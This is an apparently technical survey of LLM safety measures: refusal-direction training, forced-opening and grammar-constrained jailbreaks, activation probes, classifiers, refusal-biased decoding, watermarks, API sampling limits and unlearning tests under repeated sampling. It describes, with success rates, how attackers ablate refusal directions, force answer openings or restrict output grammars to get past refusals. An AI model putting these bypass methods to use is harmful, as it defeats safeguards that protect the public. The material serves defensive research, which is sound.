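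### Training a model to refuse without it

If refusal depends on one direction, developers can disable that direction during training and make the model learn to refuse again. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepRefusal, which removes the refusal direction at random layers and token positions during fine-tuning, so the model learns to recover from states much like those of a model under attack. DeepRefusal cut attack success rates by about 95% across four model families and six attacks.

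Coalson and Hong repeat the process to build up several independent ways of refusing. In each round they find a direction whose removal disables refusal in the current model and add it to a list. They then train the model to refuse harmful requests while the software removes every direction on the list. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the listed directions, each activation *h* becomes

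h − QQᵀh

On harmless requests, the method removes nothing and uses a second loss to keep the model's predictions close to the original model's. Coalson and Hong ran ten rounds, each with about 10,000 examples.

For Llama3-8B, removing all ten directions from the finished model raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to only 1%. A variant that removed just the latest direction in each round also found several directions that could trigger refusal, but removing them all raised the rate to 97%, so they evidently depended on one another.

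Ordinary training doesn't reliably produce this kind of redundancy. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three base models with three methods: imitation, imitation with written reasoning, and preference optimisation. Imitation with written reasoning led to a distinct internal pattern of refusal in all three models. But no method combined refusal spread over many components with intact general ability and behaviour that developers could correct with small edits.

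Coalson and Hong also removed newly estimated refusal directions from models with other defences. The figures below are the percentages of answers that were harmful, averaged over two ways of estimating the direction.

| Training | Llama2-7B | Llama3-8B | Gemma2-2B | Gemma2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 65.0 | 92.5 | 92.0 | 52.0 |
| Refusals after harmful openings | 3.8 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 32.5 |
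| Latent adversarial training | 5.0 | 37.5 | 46.8 | 0.3 |
| DeepRefusal | 1.8 | 26.8 | 11.0 | 7.8 |
| Fail-closed training | 0.8 | 8.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Fail-closed training does best overall, but its 8.5% for Llama3-8B is the average of 0% with the simple estimate of the direction and 17% with an estimate that the attacker optimises. This one new, optimised direction did more damage than the ten directions from training combined. An attacker with the weights can keep searching for more directions.

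### Redundant refusal under forced openings

Coalson and Hong designed their defence for attacks made through the prompt, but they also tested it by forcing the first 5 to 25 tokens of the answer. The defence reduced the attack success rate from 49.6% to 21.7%, averaged over five models and all forced lengths.

The trained models' rates never exceeded 5.5% on Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B, but stayed between 83.5% and 87.5% on Llama3-8B. Without Llama3-8B, the average for the other four models would fall to about 6%.

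Llama3-8B had the best results against attacks through the prompt, with an average attack success rate of 0.5%. Yet a few forced tokens still got past it, even though it had several working routes to refusal. A plausible reason is that the training examples pair each harmful request with a refusal that starts at the first word. Every new route may therefore operate at the start of the answer, so a forced opening skips them all. This wouldn't explain why the other models did so much better against forced openings. Coalson and Hong conclude that some models may still need training on this kind of attack.

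When a model has many independent routes to refusal, a persistent attacker needs more attempts to succeed. Best-of-N, an attack that keeps altering the prompt slightly until something works, succeeded on 98% of requests to the original Llama2-7B within 7,200 attempts. After fail-closed training, it succeeded on 8.4% within 1,200 attempts and 14.0% within 7,200. On Gemma2-2B, the rate after 7,200 attempts fell from 82% to 12%.

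### Reading the activations while the model runs

A developer can monitor the model for activations behind harmful text and stop the answer when they appear, instead of changing those activations. Zou and colleagues tried this with a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations at each generated token. At about the same rate of unnecessary refusals, their better probe cut average attack success on Llama-3-8B from 32.6% to 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for circuit breaking. The attackers in that test didn't know about the probe or try to fool it.

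*Any-Depth Alignment* found that a better place to look for signs of harm is the short header that chat software inserts to mark the start of each of the model's turns. Refusal training nearly always puts the refusal right after this header, so the model's assessment of whether a request is harmful becomes concentrated there. If the software inserts the header again in the middle of a harmful answer, the model reassesses what it has written and often refuses to continue.

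One version of the defence does this at regular intervals on a side copy of the conversation. It lets the model write up to 20 tokens after the header and stops the main answer if those tokens contain a refusal. Without this check, Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after 100 forced tokens, but with it the model refused over 95% of the time, even after 500.

The other version applies a linear probe (a weighted sum with a threshold) to the activations at the inserted header, without waiting for a refusal. On held-out conversations, such probes distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones with over 99.5% accuracy. As an answer got longer, the two became easier to separate at the header but harder to separate at the latest ordinary token.

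With the probe running, the refusal rate stayed near 100% across several model families for forced openings of up to 2,500 tokens. The training examples had covered only the first 500 tokens of each answer, so the signal doesn't seem to depend much on how far into the answer it is read. The signal was equally readable in a DeepSeek model that often failed to refuse when the header reappeared. The probe also kept working after fine-tuning, including fine-tuning on harmful examples, so a company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its own servers could keep the check in place.

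### J-Anchor

*J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) examines why a model doesn't refuse even when it can still detect harm deep inside a forced answer. It traces what happens at each forced token using the Jacobian lens, a technique that estimates which words an intermediate activation makes more likely later on. The paper builds a refusal score from words such as "sorry" and "cannot", and a harmfulness score from words such as "illegal" and "dangerous". A score of 0 is the average for harmless conversations, and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

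They gave Llama-3.1-8B 572 harmful requests with the same short forced opening. It succeeded on 383 of them.

| Average score | First forced token | Last forced token | Rest of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, attack succeeded | 1.57 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| Refusal, attack failed | 2.16 | 1.66 | 1.58 |
| Harmfulness, attack succeeded | 1.55 | 1.30 | 1.15 |
| Harmfulness, attack failed | 1.56 | 1.57 | 1.80 |

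When the attack succeeded, the refusal signal fell almost to the level of a harmless conversation, while the harmfulness signal stayed more than one standard deviation above its harmless level. Forced text seems to keep the model from refusing even when it still detects harm. However, the evidence is correlational, and the harmfulness signal also dropped in successful attacks, from 3.80 at the header to 1.55 at the first forced token.

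Yang and colleagues' defence restores the lost signal. It reads both scores at the header, before the attacker's text begins, and lets the model run normally if they are low. Otherwise it sets a target for each component of the refusal signal:

target = ρ · max(refusal score at the header, harmfulness score at the header)

The constant ρ is 2 or 3, depending on the model. Whenever a component falls too low, during the forced text or afterwards, the program adjusts the activations to raise it to its target.

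On three recent models, a short forced opening succeeded on 54% to 89% of requests without the defence and at most 3.8% with it. With 500 forced tokens, the defence cut the success rate from between 83% and 94% to at most 2.5%. It was weaker on a fourth model, Qwen3-8B, where 11.5% of attacks succeeded on one test set. The defence needs the harmfulness score in its target. Without it, the success rate after 500 forced tokens rose to between 9% and 24% on Qwen3.5-4B.

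The defence may not work only by restoring refusal. On Gemma 4, pushing the activations in random directions also cut the attack's success rate with the short opening from 82.7% to 0.3%, so almost any disturbance of this kind stopped the harmful answers on that model. Random directions were far less effective on the other models.

The defence's main weak point is its first reading, at the header. Yang and colleagues had another model lead Qwen3.5-4B toward a harmful answer over several turns, adapting to its replies, and then forced 500 tokens. The defence switched on in 84 of 100 conversations, and only one of those ended in a harmful answer. It never switched on in the other 16, and 13 of them ended in a harmful answer. An attacker who makes the request look harmless at the start can avoid triggering the defence.

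J-Anchor and Any-Depth Alignment leave the published weights unchanged, so anyone running the model themselves can avoid these defences by loading it in ordinary software. Attacks on the undefended model succeed at high rates.

### Sampling control compared with tampering

Yang and colleagues also tested two defences built into the model's weights against the same forced openings. These are the percentages of attacks that succeeded on StrongREJECT's 313 requests.

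| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B, short opening | Llama-3.1-8B, 500 tokens | Qwen3.5-4B, short opening | Qwen3.5-4B, 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2 | 90.4 | 77.3 | 91.7 |
| Training on refusals after harmful openings | 0.3 | 60.1 | 0.3 | 6.7 |
| Circuit breaking | 1.9 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 4.2 |
| J-Anchor (run alongside) | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

Circuit breaking held up almost as well as J-Anchor, and it would remain in place if the attacker ran the model. On Llama, training on deeper refusals failed for most requests once the forced text was long enough, whereas circuit breaking barely weakened. This is the best evidence that a defence in the weights can survive long forced openings. But the model gave only one answer in each case, using greedy decoding, so the comparison doesn't cover resampling or an attacker who picks low-ranked tokens.

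Under the judge's instructions, an answer counts as harmful if the model clearly tries to comply, even if its code contains errors. So here too, the 100% success rates against circuit breaking don't prove that the attackers got correct answers. But circuit breaking doesn't remove the knowledge the model would need to give them.

Tampering weakens some of these defences more than others. Circuit breaking doesn't work through the refusal direction, so interfering with that direction does little to weaken it. When Zou and colleagues tried this on Llama-3-8B, 91.2% of attacks succeeded on the original model and 8.7% on the circuit-broken one. But Schwinn and Geisler's optimised input vectors defeated circuit breaking completely.

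Fine-tuning gives an attacker still more freedom, because it can change how the network responds to the rerouted activations. Some developers train models to resist such changes, but this training doesn't necessarily protect the models' refusals. Others combine circuit breaking with filtered training data, so that an attacker who undoes the rerouting can extract less knowledge from the model.

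## Safeguards that depend on who runs the sampler

Like J-Anchor and Any-Depth Alignment, most safeguards that companies add after training work only while the company's software runs the model. They can be very effective, because the company can check or change every token before a user sees it. But even a company that keeps its weights private gives users some control through its API.

### Classifiers that read the answer

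An output classifier is a separate model that reads an answer and estimates whether it is harmful. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers include one that scores the partial answer at every token and can stop it midway (reviewed in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su et al., 2026). This safeguard works only if the provider holds text back until the classifier has scored it and users have no other way to reach the model.

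A classifier judges the text, so it can catch a harmful answer even if an attacker wrote the opening. But *Sockpuppetting* (Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, 2026) argues that filters offer limited protection against forced openings because these attacks act on the model's own output, and it cites an earlier evaluation in support. The argument is hard to follow for a simple forced opening, which disguises neither the request nor the answer. Text in a cipher that the classifier can't read is a more obvious problem.

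Classifiers also make mistakes, and an attacker can keep trying. Suppose a model complies every time and the classifier blocks 99% of its harmful answers, with independent errors. The attacker then needs 100 attempts on average to get one harmful answer through. By then, the provider has a record of about 99 blocked answers from one account, which it can close.

According to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 runs with safety classifiers that can decline a request. The customer's software may then send that request to another model. Reselling access doesn't necessarily remove such checks. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says that Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers still apply to requests that arrive through OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models. OpenAI lets API customers request moderation of inputs and outputs.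 This optional check protects an honest business from its users, but a malicious customer can leave it off.

### Decoding rules that favour refusal

A provider can also build refusal into the sampler. SafeDecoding, the 2024 method that raises the probability of refusal words, compares the model with a copy fine-tuned to refuse. It considers only tokens that both models rank highly and gives each a score of

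p_model + α · (p_copy − p_model)

Xu and colleagues set α to 3 and applied the rule to the first two tokens of the answer. If the model gives "Sure" a probability of 90% and "Sorry" 10%, and the copy gives the reverse, "Sure" scores −1.5 and "Sorry" scores 2.5, so the sampler picks "Sorry".

On Vicuna-7B, the rule cut the success rate of an attack that appends an optimised string to the prompt from 100% to 4%, and it slowed generation by only 7%. But in 31 of 250 responses, the model refused and then agreed to help. The main judge checked only for refusal phrases, so it would have counted these responses as safe. In a separate evaluation, GPT-4 also rated responses as much less harmful with the rule than without it.

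Refusal-gated decoding solves the narrower problem that, at high temperatures, a model sometimes complies with requests it would refuse under greedy decoding. Howard and colleagues have the sampler begin a greedy answer and compare it with a list of known refusal openings. If the complete answer still matches, the user gets that refusal. As soon as the answer stops matching, the sampler discards it and samples a new one at the chosen temperature. Most greedy answers to harmless requests stop matching within a few tokens, so the check added only 2.2% to 4.3% to the typical response time when the model didn't refuse.

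Across seven models at a temperature of 2, the method raised the share of greedy refusals that survived sampling from 91.9% to 98.3%. The benefit was larger against repeated attempts. Over ten draws, the method reduced the share of refused requests that got at least one coherent non-refusal from 14.5–38.2% to 1.5–11.9%, depending on the model.

If the gate detects a refusal, every new draw returns the same refusal, so an attacker gains nothing by resampling. This depends on greedy decoding giving the same result each time, which Larsen found it does not always do. The gate also misses refusals with unusual wording. On Qwen2.5-7B, it let 20.3% of greedy refusals through to ordinary sampling, although the model still refused in about four-fifths of those cases. The gate offers no protection when the greedy answer is harmful, as it often is after a forced opening.

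An attacker who runs the model can avoid both methods by using an ordinary sampler.

### Watermarks

Watermarks don't prevent harmful answers, but they can help to show where a text came from. In a widely used design that Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, the sampler uses a secret key and the preceding text to put a fraction γ of the vocabulary on a "green" list at each step. It then slightly raises the logits of the green tokens. Someone with the key can later count the green tokens *g* in a text of *n* tokens and calculate

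z = (g − γn) / √(nγ(1 − γ))

With γ = 0.5, an unwatermarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones. A count of 140 gives a *z* of 5.7, and the chance of an unwatermarked text scoring at least that high is less than one in a hundred million.

To watermark text, the provider must keep a key secret and use it to bias each draw. The network's own probabilities carry no watermark, so a person who samples from downloaded weights produces unmarked text. Watermarks are also weak on short or predictable text, where the sampler has few real choices.

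### What the major APIs allow

API providers decide how much of the sampling loop their customers control. As of late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic make different choices.

| Control | OpenAI, Chat Completions | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Forcing the opening | no setting for it | returns an error |
| Forcing a tool call | yes | returns an error |
| Requiring an output format | yes | yes |
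| Turning reasoning off | on some models | returns an error |
| Temperature and top-p | on some models | customers must omit them or use permitted values |

A tool call is a structured instruction to other software, such as a search engine. Forcing the model to make one prevents it from replying with an ordinary refusal, though it may still fill in the call with harmless content. GPT-OSS lost nearly all its resistance to forced openings when attackers skipped its reasoning, so the option to turn reasoning off matters too.

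On some OpenAI models, customers can also read the leading log-probabilities and use token biases to ban common refusal words. They can't use biases to write the opening of a response, because the same bias applies at every position. Newer models reject the setting that requests several answers at once, but customers can still send the same request repeatedly. Reasoning models in the GPT-5 series generally allow no sampling parameters, according to a table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, which is weaker evidence than official documentation.

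Anthropic has kept most of these limits on later models. According to its documentation, forced openings also return an error on Claude Fable 5.2, and its *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* lists sampling parameters, forced openings and forced tool calls among the settings that model rejects. Anthropic also returns the model's written reasoning to API customers in encrypted blocks. For some accounts, it rejects a request if the customer has changed the messages before such a block. This makes it harder to edit a conversation midway and have the model continue from its earlier reasoning.

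OpenAI does not offer forced openings, and one of its engineers has told developers the safety reason. Kien Do, of the security company TrendAI, quotes the engineer as saying that the feature is "so effective, it gets around some of our policy/safety training".

### The same weights behind different interfaces

Do (2026) tested forced openings on 11 models through several providers, making 420 attempts per model to get malicious code or the model's hidden instructions. The attacks succeeded in 15.7% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Flash through Google's Vertex AI and 8.3% on Claude 4 Sonnet. These are older models, and the rates are per attempt, not per request.

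The results also depended on which service hosted the model. OpenAI's API blocked forced openings on GPT-4o, but Microsoft's Azure service accepted them for the same model, and 1.4% of Do's attempts there succeeded. Amazon's Bedrock service rejected every forced opening sent to Llama-3.1-8B.

Llama's weights are public, however, so Dotsinski and Eustratiadis were able to run the same model themselves. They used 100 harmful requests and counted an attack as a success if any of three simple forced openings worked.

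| Model | At least one of three openings succeeded |
|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99% |

When asked directly, each model refused more than 93% of the requests. Qwen refused most often but was also the easiest to attack. Gemma often began to comply and then backtracked. The experiment took about 7 hours on one high-end graphics processor, compared with about 64 hours for an attack that optimised a string for each request. The requests and openings differed from Do's, but Bedrock's zero clearly comes from Amazon's rule about messages, not from the robustness of Llama's weights.

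Do also found that common programs for running models on one's own servers accept forced openings by default. A business that hosts an open model can add a check and a classifier to protect its copy from its users, but it can't protect other copies.

### Output formats that leave no room for a refusal

Developers often need a model's answer in a format that other software can read. The sampler can enforce this by ruling out every token that would break the format's grammar:

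P_G(v) = P(v) / (total probability of the allowed tokens), if v is allowed; otherwise 0

Forcing output to follow a grammar involves the same calculation as banning refusal words. If a model gives a refusal 99.9% probability but the grammar allows only program code, the sampler picks from the tokens that can begin a program, even though they share at most the remaining 0.1%.

In *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, Zhang, Lu and Li (2026) measured how constraining output to an ordinary programming-language grammar affected responses to 502 requests for malicious code. The table shows averages over two test sets. The last two columns report a stricter test, in which the judge checked whether the code did what was requested.

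| Models | Harmful, no grammar | Harmful, with grammar | Did what was asked, no grammar | Did what was asked, with grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five run locally | 54.9% | 81.8% | 36.6% | 54.6% |
| Five used through APIs | 22.0% | 67.4% | 11.0% | 36.6% |

For GPT-5, one of the API models, the rate of harmful answers on one test set rose from 32.1% to 55.5%. GPT-5 often got around the restriction by writing a program that did nothing. When the experimenters tightened the grammar to exclude the usual placeholder, the rate rose to 70.3%. A refusal in code is therefore no safer than a refusal in English if it always takes the same form. A language model judged the answers, and it agreed with human labels about 85% of the time on the stricter test.

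Zhang and colleagues also trained models to write varied, harmless code unrelated to the request whenever the grammar prevented them from answering in English. On Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, this cut the rate of harmful answers under the grammar from 83.1% to 5.6%, while training on ordinary refusals only reduced it to 77.4%. When an attacker could revise the grammar up to ten times, the rate stayed below 13% on all three models they trained. This protection is in the weights, so it remains when someone downloads the model. But it works by making harmless code more likely than malicious code, and an attacker who controls individual tokens has more ways to get past it than one who can only choose a grammar.

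Providers could withdraw grammars, but many customers rely on them. Anthropic still offers structured outputs on Claude Fable 5.1, although it rejects forced openings. The risk depends on the format. A form with a free-text field leaves the model room to refuse, while a programming language leaves much less. An output classifier can inspect the result in either case.

### How much each reply reveals

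Even without control of the sampler, an attacker can use the information in each reply to plan the next request. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, relate the number of queries an attack needs to how much each one reveals. Let Z be everything the attacker can see in a reply, and T the property they want to learn, such as whether a certain approach makes the model comply. The mutual information I(Z;T) is the number of bits by which seeing Z reduces uncertainty about T, on average. For an error rate of at most ε, the proposed minimum number of queries is

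N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I(Z;T)

An attacker who accepts a 1% error rate needs 6.6 bits of leaked information. That takes about 1,000 queries if each reply leaks 0.0066 bits, or about 33 if each leaks 0.2 bits.

The formula is wrong as a strict minimum in some cases. Suppose T is the result of a coin toss and the model states it. One reply leaks one bit, which fully reveals T, but the formula gives a minimum of seven queries. The formula is more plausible as a scaling rule for weak, noisy signals, where doubling the leakage roughly halves the number of queries.

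Kaneko and Baldwin tested this relationship on seven models with jailbreaks, attempts to extract hidden instructions, and attempts to recover unlearned text.

| What the attacker could see | Approximate number of queries needed |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 1,000 |
| Answer and logits | 100 |
| Answer and written reasoning | a few dozen |

For attacks that adapted to each reply, the number of queries needed was almost exactly inversely proportional to the estimated leakage. Attacks that only paraphrased the request needed far more queries and didn't follow this pattern, because they didn't use information from earlier replies. In the jailbreak tests, an attack counted as successful if a moderation classifier flagged the answer, so these counts don't measure how many queries it takes to get correct instructions.

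A provider can hide logits and reasoning and limit the number of queries, but none of these safeguards applies to someone who has the weights. For an attacker who has to go through the provider, the query limit may get in the way of an attack that needs a thousand queries, but probably not one that needs thirty.

### What a provider can guarantee

A provider can check every output for a given text before it leaves the server, which guarantees that the service never sends that text, even though the model might still produce it. This works only for a list of exact texts. For harmful content in general, the provider depends on a classifier that makes mistakes.

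A provider can also limit how many answers each account can draw, so that a rare harmful answer stays unlikely. In the earlier example, a refusing model gave a useful harmful answer once in 200,000 draws. An account limited to 1,000 draws has a 0.5% chance of getting one. Someone with a hundred such accounts has a 39% chance, so the provider also needs to know who its customers are. Anthropic goes further with Claude Mythos 5.2, offering it only to organisations that have passed its verification programs.

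These guarantees hold only if the weights stay secret and every route to the model enforces the same rules. GPT-4o's routes did not all enforce the same rules on forced openings. But a provider that discovers a gap can close it for all its users at once. A publisher of open weights can release a safer version but can't recall the copies people already have. It can promise only safety properties that hold under any sampler, and very few do if the network still contains dangerous knowledge.

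## Unlearning tested by repeated sampling

Unlearning would protect a model under any sampler if it removed the dangerous knowledge, but it is hard to tell whether it has. A direct question can get the same wrong answer from a model that has lost a fact and from one that has only become unlikely to state it.

### How the main methods work

Most methods use two sets of text. The forget set contains the material to remove, and the retain set contains material that the model should still handle normally. Training minimises

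forget loss + λ · retain loss

where λ sets the balance. Ordinary training raises log π(y | x), the log-probability that the model π gives to an answer *y* after a request *x*. Gradient ascent does the reverse, using log π(y | x) itself as the forget loss. Gradient difference, or GradDiff, adds ordinary training on a retained request x′ and its answer y′:

log π(y | x) − λ · log π(y′ | x′)

The first term has no minimum, so training can always reduce it further by making the forgotten answer less likely. Continuing to do this can damage the rest of the model.

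Negative preference optimisation (NPO) limits the pressure by comparing the model with a frozen copy of the original, π₀:

(2/β) · log(1 + (π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))^β)

This loss approaches zero as the answer becomes less likely than it originally was. For a loss of the same form, *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) derives the strength of the push on the log-probability as 2σ(βρ), where ρ is the log of the ratio between the new and old probabilities and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The strength starts at 1, the same as for gradient ascent. With β = 0.5, it falls to 0.002 by the time the answer is a million times less likely than before, while the strength for gradient ascent is still 1.

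RMU works on the activations instead. It picks a layer, a random direction *u* and a length *c*. If h(x) is the layer's activation on a text and h₀(x) the original model's, RMU minimises

‖h(x) − c·u‖² + λ · ‖h(x′) − h₀(x′)‖²

Later layers then receive something close to noise on the unwanted topic. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, measured the effect on Llama-3.1-8B using perplexity, the inverse of the typical probability the model gives to the next token. RMU raised perplexity about 10,000-fold on text about the unwanted topics and about 100-fold on text the model was supposed to retain from the same fields. It left perplexity on general text unchanged.

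Researchers still use these methods as baselines. In *Where, What, and How to Forget*, Das and Roy (2026) applied gradient ascent, gradient difference and a representation-based method to Qwen3-8B and tested the resulting models on WMDP, a set of four-choice questions about hazardous biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Accuracy fell from 62% to between 40% and 43%, still well above the 25% expected from guessing.

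### What a single answer can miss

Unlearning tests usually use greedy decoding. Suppose unlearning lowers the probability of the right name from 90% to 30% and raises the probability of a wrong name to 40%. Greedy decoding returns the wrong name every time, so the model appears to have forgotten the right one completely. But if an attacker samples ten answers at these probabilities, there is a 97% chance that at least one contains the right name.

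Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, therefore proposed to evaluate the whole distribution of answers. They draw *n* answers, count those that leak, and calculate an upper confidence limit on the true leak rate. If no answer leaks, the limit is

1 − α^(1/n)

where α is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. With α = 0.01 and 1,024 clean answers, the limit is about 0.45%. More draws lower it, but it never reaches zero.

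They applied this to a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Greedy answers suggested that the training had succeeded, but sampling still produced correct answers, and for 38% of the questions the upper limit on the leak rate was above 10%. The true rate for some of those questions may have been below 10%. In another test, they drew 1,024 answers to a single question about a fictitious author. Unlearning methods with identical greedy scores had very different distributions of leakage.

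As a remedy, Scholten and colleagues add a penalty to NPO that makes the model give nearly the same answer every time to questions about the forgotten material. They also set the temperature to zero when the model is confident. These changes make ordinary sampling more like greedy decoding, which can protect a company's users from accidental leaks. But anyone who runs the sampler can ignore the temperature rule, and the penalty doesn't ensure that the right answer ranks low.

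### Leak@k

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, which they revised in 2026, measure what happens when someone keeps asking. An automated judge gives each answer a leakage score *S* between 0 and 1, and leak@k is the expected highest score among *k* independent draws:

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, Sₖ)]

The simplest estimate is to draw *k* answers and take the highest score, but this varies a lot from one attempt to the next. Reisizadeh and colleagues instead draw *n* = 200 answers per question, sort the scores from lowest, s₍₁₎, to highest, s₍ₙ₎, set s₍₀₎ = 0, and calculate

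Σⱼ (s₍ⱼ₎ − s₍ⱼ₋₁₎) · (1 − C(j − 1, k) / C(n, k))

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from *n*, so the formula averages the highest score over every group of *k*. When scores can only be 0 or 1 and *c* of the 200 answers leak, it reduces to 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k). A question with two leaking answers out of 200 scores 0.01 at *k* = 1 and 0.87 at *k* = 128.

Average leakage can hide how much repeated sampling helps an attacker. A model unlearned with NPO leaked on 19.0% of questions under greedy decoding and in 20.5% of sampled answers. The averages were close because two shifts nearly cancelled out. Questions that were safe under greedy decoding leaked in 10.7% of sampled answers, while questions that leaked under greedy decoding did so in only 62.4%. An attacker who can sample repeatedly benefits from the first shift and loses little from the second.

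Their largest set of results uses TOFU, a collection of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors. They started from a one-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on all 200 and used each method to remove 20 of them. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another scored an answer 1 if it implied the true answer. They also tested a retrained model, which had learned about only the other 180 authors. These are the results at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 1, which removes no tokens.

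| Model | 1 draw | 8 draws | 128 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.835 |
| NPO with the entropy penalty | 0.246 | 0.514 | 0.764 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| Retrained without the 20 authors | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.204 | 0.602 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

The entropy penalty that Scholten and colleagues added to NPO didn't help here. BLUR-NPO uses NPO's forget loss but balances it against the retain loss differently. LoUK is another earlier method, and RULE is Reisizadeh and colleagues' own.

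Top-p mattered more than temperature. With a top-p of 0.2, which makes most draws nearly greedy, leakage on TOFU hardly rose with more draws, even at a temperature of 1, whereas with a top-p of 1 it rose even at a temperature of 0.2.

### How a model without the data scores

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to make models forget. But the retrained model, which was not trained on the data to be forgotten, still scored 0.622 after 128 draws, so a model could reach most of NPO's 0.745 without that data. A better measure is how much of the gap between the original and retrained models a method closes. NPO closed 69% of it at one draw and 53% at 128, while GradDiff closed only about a fifth at both. These methods left some knowledge in the models, but much less than the raw scores suggest.

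Guessing partly explains the high baseline. Many TOFU questions ask about an author's genre, identity or parents' occupations, and the retrained model has seen 180 similar biographies. If it gives the right genre in 5% of draws, it has a 99.9% chance of giving it at least once in 128 draws. The attacker still can't tell which genre is right, but leak@k scores the model as if they could.

The scoring can also be lenient. Reisizadeh and colleagues used a second benchmark, MUSE-News, to test whether a model had forgotten BBC news articles. Its score is the share of the words in the true answer that appear, in order, in the model's answer. If the true answer is "100 gigabytes", an answer with the wrong number still gets half the marks if it contains the word "gigabytes". Such errors accumulate over many draws.

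One of the MUSE questions asks for the new number of a Polish bus route that used to be 666. Under greedy decoding, the retrained model, which had not seen the article, produced irrelevant strings of characters, but within 64 draws it gave the right number, 669. A model that keeps the first two digits of the old number and picks a new last digit at random will be right about once in nine attempts. Within 128 draws, the retrained model also stated correctly that a telecoms company planned to cut 11,000 jobs. That number is harder to guess and may have come from other training text, since leaving out a set of documents doesn't remove facts that also appear elsewhere.

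Hard-to-guess facts distinguish the models much better. One TOFU question asks for the full name of an author born in Tel Aviv on a given date. In 128 draws at a temperature of 0.2, the retrained model's most revealing answer was still a wrong name, while the NPO model's was the right one. This is good evidence that NPO left the name in the network.

Drawing many samples can also hide knowledge that remains after unlearning. Suppose the retrained model answers correctly 5% of the time and the unlearned model 30% of the time. The difference is clear in leak@k at one draw, but at 128 draws both models score almost 1. The difference still matters to an attacker who picks the most common answer. Comparing how often each model answers correctly would show the difference better than comparing leak@k at 128 draws.

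*TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares the distributions directly, using a statistical test of whether an unlearned model and a retrained one differ in how strongly they prefer right answers to altered, wrong ones. A high p-value means the test found no clear difference. For NPO on Llama-3.1-8B, the p-value was 0.81 after forgetting 1% of TOFU, 0.24 after 5% and 0.00 after 10%. Forgetting more is harder, but the test also used 400 questions at 10% and only 40 at 1%, so it could detect smaller differences at 10%. The high p-value at 1% may partly reflect the small number of questions.

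### Why zero leakage is the wrong target

RULE-GradDiff scored 0.041 after 128 draws, compared with 0.622 for a model that had never seen the data. RULE starts with a model that has already been through ordinary unlearning. It draws 20 answers to each question in the forget set, adds those that the judge marks as leaks to the forget set, and trains the model again. The TOFU version repeats this three times and takes about two hours. It also adds good answers to the retain set, and the final model did slightly better than the original on questions about the other authors.

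The procedure can't distinguish remembered answers from lucky guesses, so it trains the model to avoid both. This is probably why the unlearned model ends up so far below the retrained one. A model that had no information about an author would sometimes guess the genre correctly. To be wrong almost every time, it needs some information about which answer to avoid.

Suppose an author's genre is one of eight equally plausible ones, so a model without the data gives each a probability of 12.5%. If a suppressed model gives the true genre 0.1% and every other genre about 14.3%, it will rarely output the true genre under ordinary sampling, but an attacker who reads the probabilities can identify it by its unusually low probability. The attacker must first suspect that the answer has been suppressed. Unusual behaviour can reveal the suppression, and *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned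 Models* (2026) shows that attackers can use such behaviour to recover the forgotten questions from a model's text alone. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) therefore scores how well an outsider can tell forgotten questions from similar questions about invented authors, with chance performance as the ideal.

A low leak@k score doesn't prove suppression, because a model could also get one by refusing, or by writing nonsense whenever the forgotten authors come up. A model that never had the data does none of these things. Reisizadeh and colleagues judge success by low leakage at every number of draws, so by their criteria BLUR-NPO beats the retrained model.

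*Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) provides more direct evidence of suppression. Yang and Yeung taught small models two groups of invented facts and trained matched models on only the group to be kept. After unlearning with gradient ascent or NPO, some models gave the forgotten facts a much lower probability than the matched models did. But when the facts were reworded in ways not used in any training, 77% to 87% of the models unlearned with loss-based methods, a category that includes gradient ascent and NPO, still showed signs of knowing them. Models that looked adequate on the trained wordings gave the reworded facts about 17 times the probability expected for facts they had never learned.

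The retrained baseline varies between runs. Yang and Yeung found that, for nine facts in ten, repeating the retraining could change the fact's probability by a factor of up to 2.5. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) adds that the outcome of unlearning depends on the order in which the model learned things, so the same method may give different results on two models trained on the same data in different orders. BLUR-NPO's 0.552 could therefore be within the normal variation around 0.622, but 0.041 seems very unlikely to be.

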